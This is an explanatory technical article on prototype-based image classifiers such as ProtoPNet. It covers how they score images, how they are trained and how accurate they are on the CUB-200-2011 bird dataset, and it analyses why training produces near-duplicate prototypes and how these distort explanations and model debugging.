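# Prototype-based explanations for image classifiers and the problem of near-duplicate prototypes

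## How a prototype network classifies an image and explains the result

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as bird species. Most are now deep neural networks, whose calculations involve millions of numbers that no person can follow, so researchers have looked for ways to explain their answers. One way is to explain by example. The classifier stores a set of prototypes, which are learned vectors that each represent a typical part of an image or a whole image. Each prototype is shown to the user as a patch from a training photograph. The classifier measures how closely parts of a new picture resemble the prototypes and adds up the similarities for each class. If the answer is "red-bellied woodpecker", the user sees a list of matches, such as the head in the new photograph beside the head of a woodpecker from the training set, with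 a number for how close the match is.

The more familiar alternative is a heat map made after the fact, in which a separate method colours the pixels that seem to have mattered most to a finished network's answer. That method took no part in the classification, so the map is a reconstruction. Li, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, warned that it is easy to produce several convincing explanations of the same decision that contradict each other and all miss the true reason. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *This Looks Distinctly Like That*, point to tests in which such maps depended only weakly on what the network had learned and behaved more like edge detectors. Even an accurate heat map shows only where the evidence lies, and often it highlights the whole bird. A prototype network also draws heat maps, but from the same numbers it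 adds up to reach its answer, so the explanation is guaranteed to match the arithmetic. A person looking at the patches may still not understand what they have in common.

### From whole images to parts

Li and colleagues built an early network of this kind in which each prototype represented a whole image. An encoder compressed a 28-by-28-pixel image of a handwritten digit into a code of 40 numbers, and the classifier used the distances between that code and 15 prototype codes. A decoder, trained alongside the encoder to reconstruct images from their codes, turned each prototype into a viewable image of a digit. The network classified 99.22% of the test digits correctly, compared with 99.23% for an ordinary convolutional network of similar complexity, so providing explanations barely reduced accuracy on this easy task.

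Photographs are harder to handle because a decoder trained on natural images fails to produce realistic pictures of the prototypes, and comparing whole images cannot separate the evidence of a bird's head from that of its wing. Some of the same researchers addressed both problems with ProtoPNet (prototypical part network), a model introduced in *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018), which appeared at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2019. In ProtoPNet, each prototype stands for a part of an image, and there is no decoder. Every prototype must be an exact copy of a vector that the network computed from a training photograph, so that photograph can serve as the prototype's picture.

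Most later work builds on this design. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025) surveys 53 papers on part-prototype models from leading venues between 2019 and 2025, 42 of them about images, and uses ProtoPNet to explain the whole family.

### From photograph to class score

ProtoPNet starts with a backbone, a network that turns an image into a grid of feature vectors, which are then compared with prototypes. Chen and colleagues used the convolutional layers of standard image networks (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet, in two sizes each), pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They added two small new layers on top. The backbone turns a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a 7 by 7 grid of vectors.

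Each of the 49 vectors is called a latent patch and corresponds to a region of the image. If the image is divided evenly, each region is a square of 32 by 32 pixels, although the convolutional layers also mix in information from outside the square. Depending on the backbone's settings, a latent patch holds 128, 256 or 512 numbers, each between 0 and 1.

A prototype in ProtoPNet is a vector of the same length as a latent patch, so the network can compare the two directly. Each class has ten prototypes of its own, which makes 2,000 for a set of 200 bird species. For every prototype $p_j$ the network measures the squared distance $d^2$ to each of the 49 latent patches $z$ of the image $x$, converts each distance into a similarity, and keeps the largest:

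$$g_j(x) = \max_{z \in \text{patches}(x)} \log\frac{d^2 + 1}{d^2 + \epsilon}, \qquad d^2 = \lVert z - p_j \rVert^2$$

The result is the similarity score, a single number that measures how closely the best-matching latent patch resembles the prototype. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero when the match is perfect.

The score rises as the nearest latent patch gets closer to the prototype. With $\epsilon = 0.0001$ and the patch at $d^2 = 0.1$, the fraction is 1.1 / 0.1001, or about 11, and its natural logarithm, the score, is about 2.4. At $d^2 = 0.01$, the fraction is 1.01 / 0.0101 = 100 and the score is about 4.6. An exact match gives the maximum score, log 10,000, or about 9.2. A prototype that resembles nothing in the picture scores close to zero, but never below zero. In one of the paper's illustrations, a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow scores 3.954 against a head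 prototype of its own species and 1.447 against the head of a Brewer's sparrow.

Because the score is a maximum, it does not depend on where in the picture the match occurred or whether it occurred more than once. According to Elhadri and colleagues, these models still cannot count parts or represent how parts relate to each other.

The last step is a linear layer. For each class, the network multiplies every similarity score by a weight and adds the products. The softmax function then turns the 200 class totals into probabilities. The weights are near 1 for the class's own prototypes and near zero for those of other classes, so each class's total comes almost entirely from its own ten prototypes.

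Later models often change only the similarity measure. *Beyond L2* (2026) gives the general form, in which the model takes each prototype's maximum similarity over all patches, computes a weighted sum of these maxima for each class, and chooses the class with the highest sum.

### The red-bellied woodpecker

Chen and colleagues trace how one test photograph, of a red-bellied woodpecker, gets its class total. The best-matching prototype shows a woodpecker's head and responds most strongly to the bird's head in the photograph. Another shows a wing and responds to the wing. The figures below are from Chen and colleagues, except the row for the remaining prototypes, which is the total minus the three listed.

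| Red-bellied woodpecker prototype | Similarity score | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 6.499 | 1.180 | 7.669 |
| Wing | 4.392 | 1.127 | 4.950 |
| Next on the list | 3.890 | 1.108 | 4.310 |
| Remaining prototypes | | | 15.807 |
| Total | | | 32.736 |

The network does the same for every other species. For the red-cockaded woodpecker, the three listed scores are 2.452, 2.125 and 1.945, and the total is 16.886. The red-bellied woodpecker's total is 15.85 points higher, so the network classifies the photograph as that species. Solving the formula for squared distance, again with $\epsilon = 0.0001$, gives about 0.0014 for the head match, which scored 6.499. The best match with the red-cockaded woodpecker has a squared distance of about 0.094, nearly seventy times as much.

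This explanation is very appealing because anyone can check it with a calculator. But the three matches shown account for only 16.9 of the 32.7 points. Nearly half the evidence comes from prototypes that the figure omits, so anyone auditing such a model needs the full list for a class, not just the top few rows.

### Training in three stages

Chen and colleagues train ProtoPNet using only class labels, with no annotations showing where the head or wing is. The training has three stages, which they may repeat several times.

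The opening stage is stochastic gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network in small steps that reduce a loss. It changes the backbone and the prototypes together, while the last layer stays fixed at a weight of 1 between a prototype and its own class and −0.5 between a prototype and every other class. The loss has three terms:

$$\text{cross-entropy} + \lambda_1\,\text{Clst} + \lambda_2\,\text{Sep}$$

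Cross-entropy is the standard penalty for giving the correct class a low probability. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much the other two terms count. Chen and colleagues define the cluster cost over the $n$ training images as

$$\text{Clst} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{p_j \in P_{y_i}}\ \min_{z \in \text{patches}(x_i)} \lVert z - p_j \rVert^2$$

where $y_i$ is the correct class of image $x_i$ and $P_{y_i}$ is the set of prototypes that belong to that class. The two minimums pick out the closest pair that one can form from a latent patch of the image and a prototype of its class. Clst is low when that single pair is close. It rewards a model in which every woodpecker photograph contains at least one patch that lies near at least one woodpecker prototype, and it places no demand on the other nine.

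The separation cost has the same shape with the opposite sign, and it runs over the prototypes of all the other classes:

$$\text{Sep} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{p_j \notin P_{y_i}}\ \min_{z \in \text{patches}(x_i)} \lVert z - p_j \rVert^2$$

Sep has a minus sign, so training lowers it by increasing the distance between an image and the nearest prototype of any wrong class. A prototype that showed only a patch of sky would lie close to photographs of every species and would raise Sep. The fixed weight of −0.5 has a similar effect, because a strong match with a prototype of another class lowers the correct class's total. Both the Sep term and the negative weight favour parts that are typical of one species and absent from the others.

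After this stage the prototypes are still free-floating vectors with no picture attached. Projection gives them one. It replaces each prototype with the nearest latent patch from a training image of its class:

$$p_j \leftarrow \arg\min_{z \in Z_k} \lVert z - p_j \rVert$$

where $Z_k$ contains all the latent patches of all the training images in the prototype's class $k$. A species with 30 training photographs offers 30 × 49 = 1,470 candidates. The search takes about as much computation as an ordinary layer of the network.

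Projection moves the prototypes, so it can change the model's answers. Chen and colleagues prove a limit on this effect. If the prototypes move only slightly and certain other conditions hold, projection can lower the total of the correct class by at most $m \log((1+\delta)(2-\delta))$ and raise any other total by at most the same amount, where $m$ is the number of prototypes per class and $\delta$ is a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how far the prototypes moved. An image that the network classified correctly therefore keeps its label if the top two classes were at least twice that amount apart. Because $(1+\delta)(2-\delta)$ always exceeds 2, the bound with ten prototypes per class is always above 6.9 points, and the theorem guarantees the label only for images with a lead of nearly 14 points or more. That could include an image with a lead like the woodpecker's, but not one where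 two sparrows have nearly equal totals.

Willard, Mokel and colleagues (2024), in *This Looks Better than That*, note that in practice projection may lower accuracy early in training, and that the effect settles down later. Because these drops would make an ordinary stopping rule unreliable, they separately track the best accuracy just before projection and the best just after it, and stop training only when three projections in a row improve neither.

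In the final stage, Chen and colleagues freeze the backbone and the prototypes and fit the weights of the last layer. The loss is cross-entropy plus a penalty on the absolute size of every weight that links a prototype to a class other than its own. The penalty drives those weights from −0.5 towards zero. Without it, the model could classify by elimination, for example labelling a bird a woodpecker because nothing in the image looks like a gull, which is a poor explanation. With everything else frozen, the problem is convex, so gradient methods cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally optimal. The original procedure only pushes the unwanted weights towards zero, although Elhadri and colleagues describe the weights of ProtoPNet's last layer as restricted to positive numbers. An auditor should therefore check the actual values for small negative contributions.

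Alternating between stages makes these models awkward to train. In *OPAL*, Carretero, Angulo and colleagues (2026) call this a "moving target" problem because the prototypes have to settle in a space that the backbone keeps changing. Every extra loss term also adds a constant to tune for each new dataset.

### Turning a prototype into a picture

Projection ties each prototype to one training photograph, but the user still needs to see which part of the photograph it stands for. Chen and colleagues run that photograph through the trained network and compute the prototype's activation map, a heat map of its similarity to every latent patch of the image. They enlarge the 7-by-7 map to the full 224 by 224 pixels by interpolation, find the value that 95% of the pixels fall below, and cut out the smallest rectangle that contains every pixel at or above that value. These pixels number about 2,500,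 so the rectangle has at least about the area of a 50-by-50 square, and it is larger if the pixels are scattered. An activation map on the test photograph also shows the user which part of the new bird matched the prototype.

Rectangles are imprecise. One drawn around a bird's eye also includes some of the beak and whatever is behind the head, and Elhadri and colleagues point out that users can then read into the patch whatever they expected to find. The similarity score does not resolve this ambiguity, because it does not show whether colour, shape or texture produced the match.

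One can also start from a prototype in a trained model and retrieve the patches nearest to it in the whole dataset. Chen and colleagues did this for three prototypes and found the heads of black-footed albatrosses for one, the yellow wing stripes of golden-winged warblers for another, and the feet of gulls for the third. When the nearest training patches come from a mixture of species, the prototype usually shows background and can be pruned automatically.

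The paper also reports the three prototypes nearest to a photograph of a Florida jay and to one of a cardinal. In both cases, all three belonged to the right species. The jay's prototypes all showed wings, and the cardinal's all showed heads. The paper reasonably presents this as evidence that the matching works, but the repeated body parts also suggest that prototypes of one class can duplicate each other.

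### Accuracy on CUB-200-2011

The standard test for these models is CUB-200-2011, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (Wah, Branson and colleagues, 2011) describes the set, which has roughly twice as many photographs per species as an earlier collection and adds the locations of 15 body parts. Each photograph also comes with 312 yes-or-no attributes and a box around the bird. Several online workers filtered the images and labels. The catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, lists 5,994 images for training and 5,794 for testing, or about 30 training photographs per species. ProtoPNet uses the boxes to crop the pictures but ignores the part locations, so those locations can be used afterwards to check what the prototypes respond to.

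The table shows the average accuracy, in percent, that Chen and colleagues reported in 2019 over three runs on cropped images. The plain network is the same backbone without prototypes, trained on the same images.

| Backbone | ProtoPNet | Plain network | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1 | 74.6 | +1.5 |
| VGG-19 | 78.0 | 75.1 | +2.9 |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2 | 82.3 | −3.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0 | 81.5 | −3.5 |
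| DenseNet-121 | 80.2 | 80.5 | −0.3 |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1 | 82.2 | −2.1 |

Using prototypes lowered accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points, but raised it with the two VGG backbones. Summing the class totals of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8% but tripled the number of prototypes to read. On uncropped photographs, single models reached 72.7% to 75.7% accuracy.

These figures are now out of date. Jia and colleagues report 88.4% accuracy for AMP, a 2026 model that keeps the prototypes of a class at right angles to each other. In the same comparison, the plain network reaches 85.1% and ProtoPNet 84.0%. The best black-box model in the comparison is PMG, which was designed for fine distinctions between similar classes. It reaches 89.2%, 0.8 percentage points more than AMP.

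Some of the rise since 2019 has causes other than better prototype models. The 2026 tests used crops of 448 pixels instead of 224, and the backbone behind the 88.4% was pretrained on iNaturalist, a large collection of wildlife photographs. With DenseNet-161, which was not pretrained on iNaturalist, the 2019 design scored 80.1% in the original study and 83.3% in the 2026 tests. *Diverse by Design* (2026) reports 81.57% for its new model, also with DenseNet-161 and ten prototypes per class.

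The accuracy lost by using the original ProtoPNet also varies with the backbone. On ConvNeXt-Tiny, a more recent convolutional network, Carretero and colleagues list ProtoPNet at 79.2% and the plain network at 84.2%, a loss of 5 points, while their own model, OPAL, reaches 85.6%. Another team has closely reproduced at least one recent result. *DisParQ* (2026) describes a rerun of ProtoQuant, another prototype model, that scored 87.0% on cropped photographs, compared with the 86.9% originally reported.

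Caltech, which hosts the dataset, warns that some of the test photographs may also be in ImageNet. The warning applies to most of these numbers, because a backbone trained on ImageNet may already have been trained on those photographs. This could raise the scores of both plain networks and prototype networks, so it matters less for the gap between them than for the scores themselves.

Willard and colleagues give a stronger reason to be careful with comparisons between prototype models. They replaced distance with cosine similarity (which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths) in the 2019 design, then ran an automatic search over the training settings for 12 days of computing time per backbone. On uncropped photographs with a ResNet-50 backbone, the tuned version reached 86.4%, compared with the 81.1% they list for the original ProtoPNet. This matches the figure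 they list for Deformable ProtoPNet, a later model whose prototypes can change shape. Another tuned version reached 87.0%, at the time the highest accuracy of any prototype model on the uncropped photographs, but they chose that version by its score on the test images. For all six backbones, cosine models with untuned starting settings beat the best distance-based models the search found. Much of the progress that later papers credited to new kinds of prototype may therefore have come from the similarity measure and tuning. Higher accuracy is weak evidence for a new method unless the older model used the same similarity measure and was tuned as thoroughly.

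## Deciding when two prototypes count as duplicates

Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*, trained a ProtoPNet on CUB-200-2011 and compared all ten prototypes of a class side by side. For the western grebe, a long-necked waterbird, five of the ten showed the neck. For the red-breasted merganser, a diving duck, two showed the neck and two showed background, and some of the repeats came from the same training photograph. Repeats also appeared in a second model, trained on 30 classes of everyday images. For the class "snowmobile", three of its prototypes showed skis, two showed the whole vehicle and three showed the background.

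Whether five neck patches amount to one prototype or five depends on what one compares. There are four reasonable choices.

| Sense of "duplicate" | Two prototypes are duplicates if | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | projection replaced both with the same latent patch of the same training photograph | the vectors, which are identical |
| Nearby vectors | their vectors lie within a small distance or angle of each other | the distance or angle |
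| Shared region | their best matches fall on the same region of new images | the activation maps |
| Same part | a person sees the same body part in both pictures | the displayed patches |

Exact copies are duplicates in every sense, because identical vectors give identical activation maps and the user sees the same picture twice. Prototypes that differed before projection can become exact copies if they have the same nearest latent patch. The other three senses often give different results, so a model can have duplicates in one sense but not in another.

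### Nearby vectors can score differently

In *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020) treated two prototypes of a class as identical if the distance between them was zero, and as visually similar if it was above zero but below 0.15. They found this cut-off suitable for their own model, but it may not suit another backbone.

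Two prototypes within the cut-off can still give quite different scores, because ProtoPNet's similarity formula is steep near a perfect match. The woodpecker head that scored 6.499 in the earlier example was about 0.04 away from its prototype. A second prototype 0.15 away from the first would be between about 0.11 and 0.19 away from the same patch, so it would score between 3.4 and 4.4. A user would see two woodpecker heads that look alike, with one scoring two to three points higher. The user would consider them duplicates, but replacing one with the other would change the classifier's totals.

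Conversely, prototypes with the same meaning may lie far apart, for example because the colours in their source photographs differ. *ProtoPShare* (2020), which introduced a method for merging prototypes, offers this hypothesis to explain a peak in the distribution of distances between prototypes. If it is right, a search for nearby vectors will miss some pairs that users would call the same part.

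### Vectors at right angles can share a region

It is tempting to assume that prototypes at right angles to each other must respond to different parts of the image. A small example shows why this is wrong. Take two prototypes of length one, $p_1 = (1, 0)$ and $p_2 = (0, 1)$, and a latent patch halfway between them, $z = (1/\sqrt{2},\ 1/\sqrt{2})$. Then

$$\cos(z, p_1) = \cos(z, p_2) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.71$$

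The two prototype vectors are completely dissimilar, yet both match the patch equally well. If no other patch in the image has a higher cosine similarity with either prototype, both activation maps peak at the same place and the user sees two boxes around the same part of the bird. This can happen even when the match is far from perfect, because the similarity score is a maximum over patches and the best-matching patch only has to score higher than the others in that image.

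Orthogonality does limit how closely several prototypes can match the same patch. For any one patch, the squared cosines with a set of orthonormal prototypes add up to at most 1. If one prototype matches the patch at 0.9, another can reach at most 0.44, and ten prototypes that match it equally can reach at most 0.32 each. Two prototypes therefore can't both match a patch almost perfectly, but they can easily have their best match in the same place.

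Carretero and colleagues showed that this happens in trained models. Their model, OPAL, has five fixed orthonormal prototypes per class, which compete for each location in the image. They switched off the competition but kept the orthonormal prototypes. Their reported figures imply that the five prototypes of a class then peaked, on average, at only 1.9 different cells of the feature grid on CUB-200-2011, and at 1.3 on a dataset of cat and dog breeds. With the competition on, both averages were above 4.9. Jia and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about AMP, which also uses orthonormal prototypes. They note that concentrating each activation map on a small area does not stop several maps from sharing that area, and they penalise overlap separately.

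### The same part can supply different evidence

*Diverse by Design* defines two prototypes of the same part as redundant only to the extent that they activate on the same pixels. Two prototypes of a wing therefore do not have to be redundant; in the paper's example, one responds to the wing tip and the other to the wing bar, a stripe across the feathers.

Even that test can be too strict, because prototypes that respond to the same pixels may respond to different properties of them. Nauta and colleagues examined this by shifting the hue of photographs, reducing their saturation, reducing their contrast, warping their shapes or smoothing away their texture, and recording how far each change lowered a prototype's similarity score. A large drop meant that the property mattered to the match. They tested four white pelican prototypes that a person would find very similar. On one test photograph,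 one prototype's match depended mostly on shape and contrast, two prototypes' matches depended on hue, and the fourth's depended on texture.

The same method showed that people can badly misjudge what a single prototype represents. One prototype seemed to show webbed feet, but its score depended mainly on hue, and its closest matches among other species were birds with red feet. Another showed a red eye but matched dark-eyed birds with light and dark stripes around the eye. People who misread individual prototypes this way will also misjudge whether two of them represent the same thing.

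Pairs like the pelicans seem to be uncommon. Nauta and colleagues compared the visually similar pairs across all the bird species and found that most depended on much the same properties, while only a few complemented each other. The method is approximate, since smoothing away texture can also alter shape slightly, but their results support presuming that two prototypes that look alike are redundant until a test shows a difference.

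Users' judgments of redundancy can be hard to interpret. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues asked 15 people whether prototypes from ten everyday classes were useful and whether they were redundant. The researchers could not tell whether a prototype marked "not redundant" was distinct or had meant nothing to the participant. A better questionnaire would ask what each prototype shows before asking whether two prototypes show the same thing.

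The pelican prototypes are awkward for an auditor because the classifier distinguishes between them but they look the same to a user who sees only the patches. Deleting one would discard evidence, and leaving them as they are would give the user four rows that look like one reason. The remedy is better labels, such as "white colour" or "shape of the neck", rather than a smaller model.

### Accuracy does not reveal exact copies

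One might expect a model that wastes half its prototypes to do worse on a test set. For exact copies this is impossible to detect, and the reason is simple arithmetic. Two identical vectors have the same distance to every latent patch of every image, so their similarity scores are always equal. If the score is $s$ and the weights are $w_1$ and $w_2$, the pair contributes

$$w_1 s + w_2 s = (w_1 + w_2)\,s$$

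to the class total. Suppose that two copies of a wing prototype each score 4.4 at weight 1. Together they add 4.4 + 4.4 = 8.8 points. A single copy at weight 2 adds 2 × 4.4 = 8.8 points. On another photograph the score might be 1.3, and both versions would add 2.6. The same holds for the weights that link the copies to other classes, so the two models give every class the same total on every image. They have the same accuracy and make the same mistakes.

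Duplicate prototypes also make the weights in the explanation misleading. In ProtoPNet, both copies start at weight 1 and receive the same updates when the last layer is fitted, so they finish with equal weights. Each copy's row then shows only half the influence of the part they represent.

Prototypes that share only a region can give different scores, so they can raise or lower accuracy. When Carretero and colleagues switched off the competition in OPAL, accuracy on CUB-200-2011 fell from 85.6% to 82.0%. Accuracy rose from 92.8% to 93.2% on the cat and dog breeds, even though the five prototypes now covered little more than one location, and it also rose slightly on a larger set of dog breeds. Someone choosing by accuracy alone would therefore pick the version with worse explanations on two of the five datasets.

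### What duplicates do to an explanation

The most obvious harm of duplicate prototypes is that they make one reason look like several. Suppose each of the grebe's ten prototypes earns 4 points on some photograph. The five neck prototypes then supply 20 of the 40 points, and a reader sees five apparent confirmations. If all five respond to the same thing, they are not independent. A reed in front of the neck could lower all five scores at once, which a reader of the list would have no reason to expect.

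Duplicate prototypes also take up places that other parts could have filled. *Diverse by Design* shows a ProtoPNet class in which six of ten prototypes fall on nearly identical wing patterns, while other parts of the bird have no prototype at all. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues found the same fault in a much simpler setting. They rendered scenes for three classes, each with two solid shapes that appeared in no other class, and gave ProtoPNet two prototypes per class, enough for one per shape. In each class, the two prototypes were similar and covered only one of the shapes. Either shape was enough to identify the class, so classification did not suffer, but a user could not learn from the explanation that the other shape was there.

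Duplicates cause the most trouble when someone tries to correct a model. *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2022) describes a case in which every training photograph of the crested auklet, a seabird, contains a blue square. The model learns a prototype of the square, and a user rightly rejects it. If the model had two copies of that prototype, each with weight 1, deleting one would only halve the points the square earns. Refitting the last layer could then raise the remaining copy's weight to 2, which would restore every class total exactly and undo the user's correction.

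*Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar case in a real model. Its tool removes a prototype the user dislikes and finds new last-layer weights that keep the model nearly as good on the training data. In the paper's example, removing prototype 414 roughly doubled the weight of prototype 415. The two looked fairly different, so a prototype does not have to be a copy to take over another's role. The tool also warns the user when no good model exists without a given prototype. This check is useful, but it can mislead when duplicates are tested one at a time. Each of two copies will seem dispensable because the other can replace it, even if removing both would leave no good model.

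Bontempelli and colleagues avoid the problem by rejecting the content of a prototype instead of the prototype itself. Their method, ProtoPDebug, stores the image patch that the user rejected and retrains the network with a penalty. For each class, the penalty is the strongest response of any of the class's prototypes to any rejected patch. If training pushes one copy away from the blue square, the other copy then has the strongest response, so the penalty applies to it. The penalty also makes the network less likely to learn the square again. The method requires another round of training, which Donnelly and colleagues designed their tool to avoid.

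### The case for leaving duplicates alone

There are reasons to tolerate duplicates. Exact copies do not change predictions, and repetition can act as a weight. During the main stage of ProtoPNet's training, every prototype has a fixed weight of 1 for its own class, so using more neck prototypes can give the neck more influence. On this view, five neck prototypes correctly show the user that a grebe's neck matters a great deal. Chen and colleagues did not treat the repeated wings and heads in their jay and cardinal examples as a fault, and their most accurate model was the combined one, which had the most prototypes per class.

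Another reason to keep near-copies is that the same part can look different from one photograph to the next. When Sinhamahapatra and colleagues rotated a photograph of a western grebe by 25 degrees, one of its three closest prototypes was now a background patch from another species. When they cropped the photograph to the head, two of the three closest came from other species. A model this sensitive to pose might well need several neck prototypes to recognise necks at different angles.

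The argument about weights is weak, however, because the explanation already has a column for weights. One row that reads "neck, weight 5" conveys the neck's importance better than five rows that the user has to recognise as repeats and add up. Merging exact copies does not change any prediction, as the arithmetic above shows. The argument also does not help with correcting a model, where hidden copies cause serious problems.

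The argument about pose is stronger, but it has to be shown to hold for the prototypes in question. Two neck prototypes are both useful if they match different photographs, but not if their similarity scores rise and fall together across the test set. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues judged that most of the repeats they saw added no new view of the part.

### How many prototypes a class needs

In their survey, Elhadri and colleagues name the quality and number of prototypes as the main issue for these models, ahead of problems with training, evaluation and use on other tasks. They treat redundancy as part of the question of number and don't rank it separately. Early models gave every class the same fixed number of prototypes. Elhadri and colleagues attribute many redundant prototypes to this, partly because some parts distinguish groups of classes rather than single classes. Later methods reduce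 the repetition, but according to the survey none identifies the best number. A smaller set is easier to read, but a larger one lets the model learn more meaningful prototypes.

Carretero and colleagues tested OPAL with one, three, five and ten prototypes per class on five datasets. On average, it was about 1 percentage point less accurate than the plain network with one prototype and about 1.25 points more accurate with three or more. With ten, most prototypes still fell on informative parts of the object, but a few fell on regions of little relevance or on the background. A class seems to have a limited number of distinguishing parts, so requiring ten distinct prototypes for the western grebe could replace some of the repeated neck prototypes with patches of water.

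## Why training produces near-duplicate prototypes

ProtoPNet's training loss has no term that compares two prototypes of the same class. Clst and Sep depend only on the nearest prototypes, and cross-entropy depends only on the class totals. Ten woodpecker prototypes that all show the head can therefore give as low a loss as ten that show different parts, as long as the class totals and the nearest matches are equally good. The loss thus permits duplicates, and the gradient's effect on each prototype explains why training so often produces them.

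### How cross-entropy moves each prototype

During the main stage of training, when Chen and colleagues hold the last layer's weights at 1 and −0.5, raising one similarity score by a point widens the class's lead over each rival by 1.5 points. For a prototype $p_j$ of class $c$ and a training image $x$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{CE}}{\partial p_j} = a(x)\,\frac{\partial g_j(x)}{\partial p_j}, \qquad a(x) = \begin{cases} -1.5\,(1-\pi_c(x)) & \text{if } x \text{ belongs to class } c\\ \phantom{-}1.5\,\pi_c(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

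where CE is the cross-entropy for that image, $g_j(x)$ is the similarity score and $\pi_c(x)$ is the probability the network gives to class $c$.

The factor $a(x)$ is the same for all ten prototypes of the class. If the network gives a woodpecker photograph a 60% probability of being a woodpecker, $a(x)$ is −0.6. The other factor depends only on the prototype and its nearest latent patch. The positions of the other nine prototypes affect a prototype's update only through $\pi_c$, which scales all ten updates equally. For a given $\pi_c$, a prototype near the woodpecker's head therefore gets the same push towards it whether zero or five other prototypes are already there.

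Duplicates can lower the loss. In the woodpecker example, the head prototype scored 6.5 and the wing prototype 4.4. With both weights at 1, replacing the wing prototype with a copy of the head prototype would raise the woodpecker total by 2.1 points on that photograph. The wing prototype would add more to the total in a photograph where a branch hides the head, but if most photographs show the head clearly, the copy gives a higher average total. Considered separately, each prototype does best by matching the patch that most reliably identifies the species.

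Photographs of other species narrow the choice further. For these, $a(x)$ is positive, so training moves the prototype away from the nearest patch in the photograph, most strongly when the network mistakes the bird for a woodpecker. Together with Sep, this pushes prototypes away from the parts that related species share. If a grebe differs from its relatives mainly in the neck, few places other than the neck are left for its prototypes.

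Once two prototypes of a class reach the same point, cross-entropy cannot separate them, since their scores and gradients are always equal. Clst and Sep can separate them, because each uses a single nearest prototype per image, and when the two copies tie, the software may update only one. But Clst moves that copy towards the same patches as the other, so nothing keeps the two apart.

Clst encourages a little variety. While two prototypes are apart, each moves only towards the photographs for which it is the nearest prototype, so one could specialise in males and another in females. But this variety is only across photographs, so both prototypes could still show the neck. If one prototype is the nearest to every photograph of its class, the other nine get no gradient from Clst.

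### The pull is stronger at close range

ProtoPNet's similarity formula makes it hard for a prototype to leave a part it has found. Differentiating the score with respect to the distance $d$ to the nearest patch gives the strength of the pull:

$$\left|\frac{dg}{dd}\right| = \frac{2d\,(1-\epsilon)}{(d^2+1)(d^2+\epsilon)}$$

With $\epsilon = 0.0001$, as in the earlier examples, the values are:

| Distance to the patch | Strength of the pull |
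|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 |
| 0.1 | 19.6 |
| 0.01 | 100 |

The pull is strongest at about $d = 0.01$ and falls to zero at a perfect match ($d = 0$). Two latent patches, each made of 128 numbers between 0 and 1, can be as far apart as 11.3, so a distance of 1 is not large.

If the network is equally unsure of every photograph, a head at distance 0.1 in one photograph pulls on a prototype about as hard as twenty photographs together whose nearest patches are at distance 1. A species in CUB-200-2011 has only about 30 training photographs, so a prototype that has come close to a head will tend to stay there, even if the wing has no prototype. The strong pull at short distances may also explain why many repeats are near-copies rather than exact ones, since two prototypes can settle beside the heads of two different birds.

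Training also updates the backbone. Because the score depends only on the difference between patch and prototype, the gradient moves the matched patch towards the prototype as well as the prototype towards the patch. Several prototypes near the head can therefore pull the head patches of many photographs closer together, which makes the head an even more reliable match.

The steep pull at close range is specific to ProtoPNet's logarithmic score. In models that use cosine similarity, the pull is proportional to the sine of the angle between patch and prototype, so it weakens as they align. Steepness therefore cannot explain duplicates in those models, but a loss that never compares prototypes with each other does not discourage duplicates under either measure.

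### The fixed quota and projection

ProtoPNet assigns ten prototypes to every class, whether or not the class has ten distinguishing parts. Because similarity scores are never negative, an extra prototype can only add to the class total, and training has no way to leave one unused. When Jia and colleagues let their model switch off some of the ten prototypes it started with, it used three for most bird images and four for most car images. Their loss includes a penalty that encourages switching prototypes off, so these figures do not measure how many distinguishing parts a class has, but they suggest that classification needs fewer than ten.

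An overly large quota cannot be the whole cause, though, because duplicates still appeared in the rendered scenes of Sinhamahapatra and colleagues, where the quota matched the number of distinctive shapes. The gradient account predicts this result, since the loss did not favour covering the second shape.

Projection can then turn near-copies into exact copies. If the candidate patches lie at 0 and 1 on a line, prototypes at 0.2 and 0.4 both move to 0 and become identical. Projection can also separate a close pair, since prototypes at 0.4 and 0.6 move to 0 and 1. But a merger is harder to reverse than a separation. If training returns to gradient descent after projection, as Chen and colleagues allow, cross-entropy gives the merged prototypes the same gradient from then on.

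### The argument from neural collapse

Jia and colleagues instead call duplication "a geometric inevitability" of training with cross-entropy and trace it to neural collapse. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) found this pattern in ordinary image classifiers in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. They trained VGG, ResNet and DenseNet networks on seven datasets and continued long after the networks reached 99.9% training accuracy, or 99.6% for ImageNet. Each network turned an image into one final vector and applied a linear classifier to it. As training continued, the final vectors of each class converged on their average. The class averages, measured from the overall average, approached equal lengths and spread out at equal angles, as far apart as possible.

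The argument that this produces duplicate prototypes has three premises:

1. Training continues into the late phase.
2. In that phase, all the latent patches from a class's photographs converge on a single point, the class average.
3. Prototypes that are free to move follow the patches to that point.

Every prototype of the class therefore ends up as the same vector. Jia and colleagues conclude that cross-entropy will eventually outweigh a soft penalty for similar prototypes, and propose a hard constraint instead.

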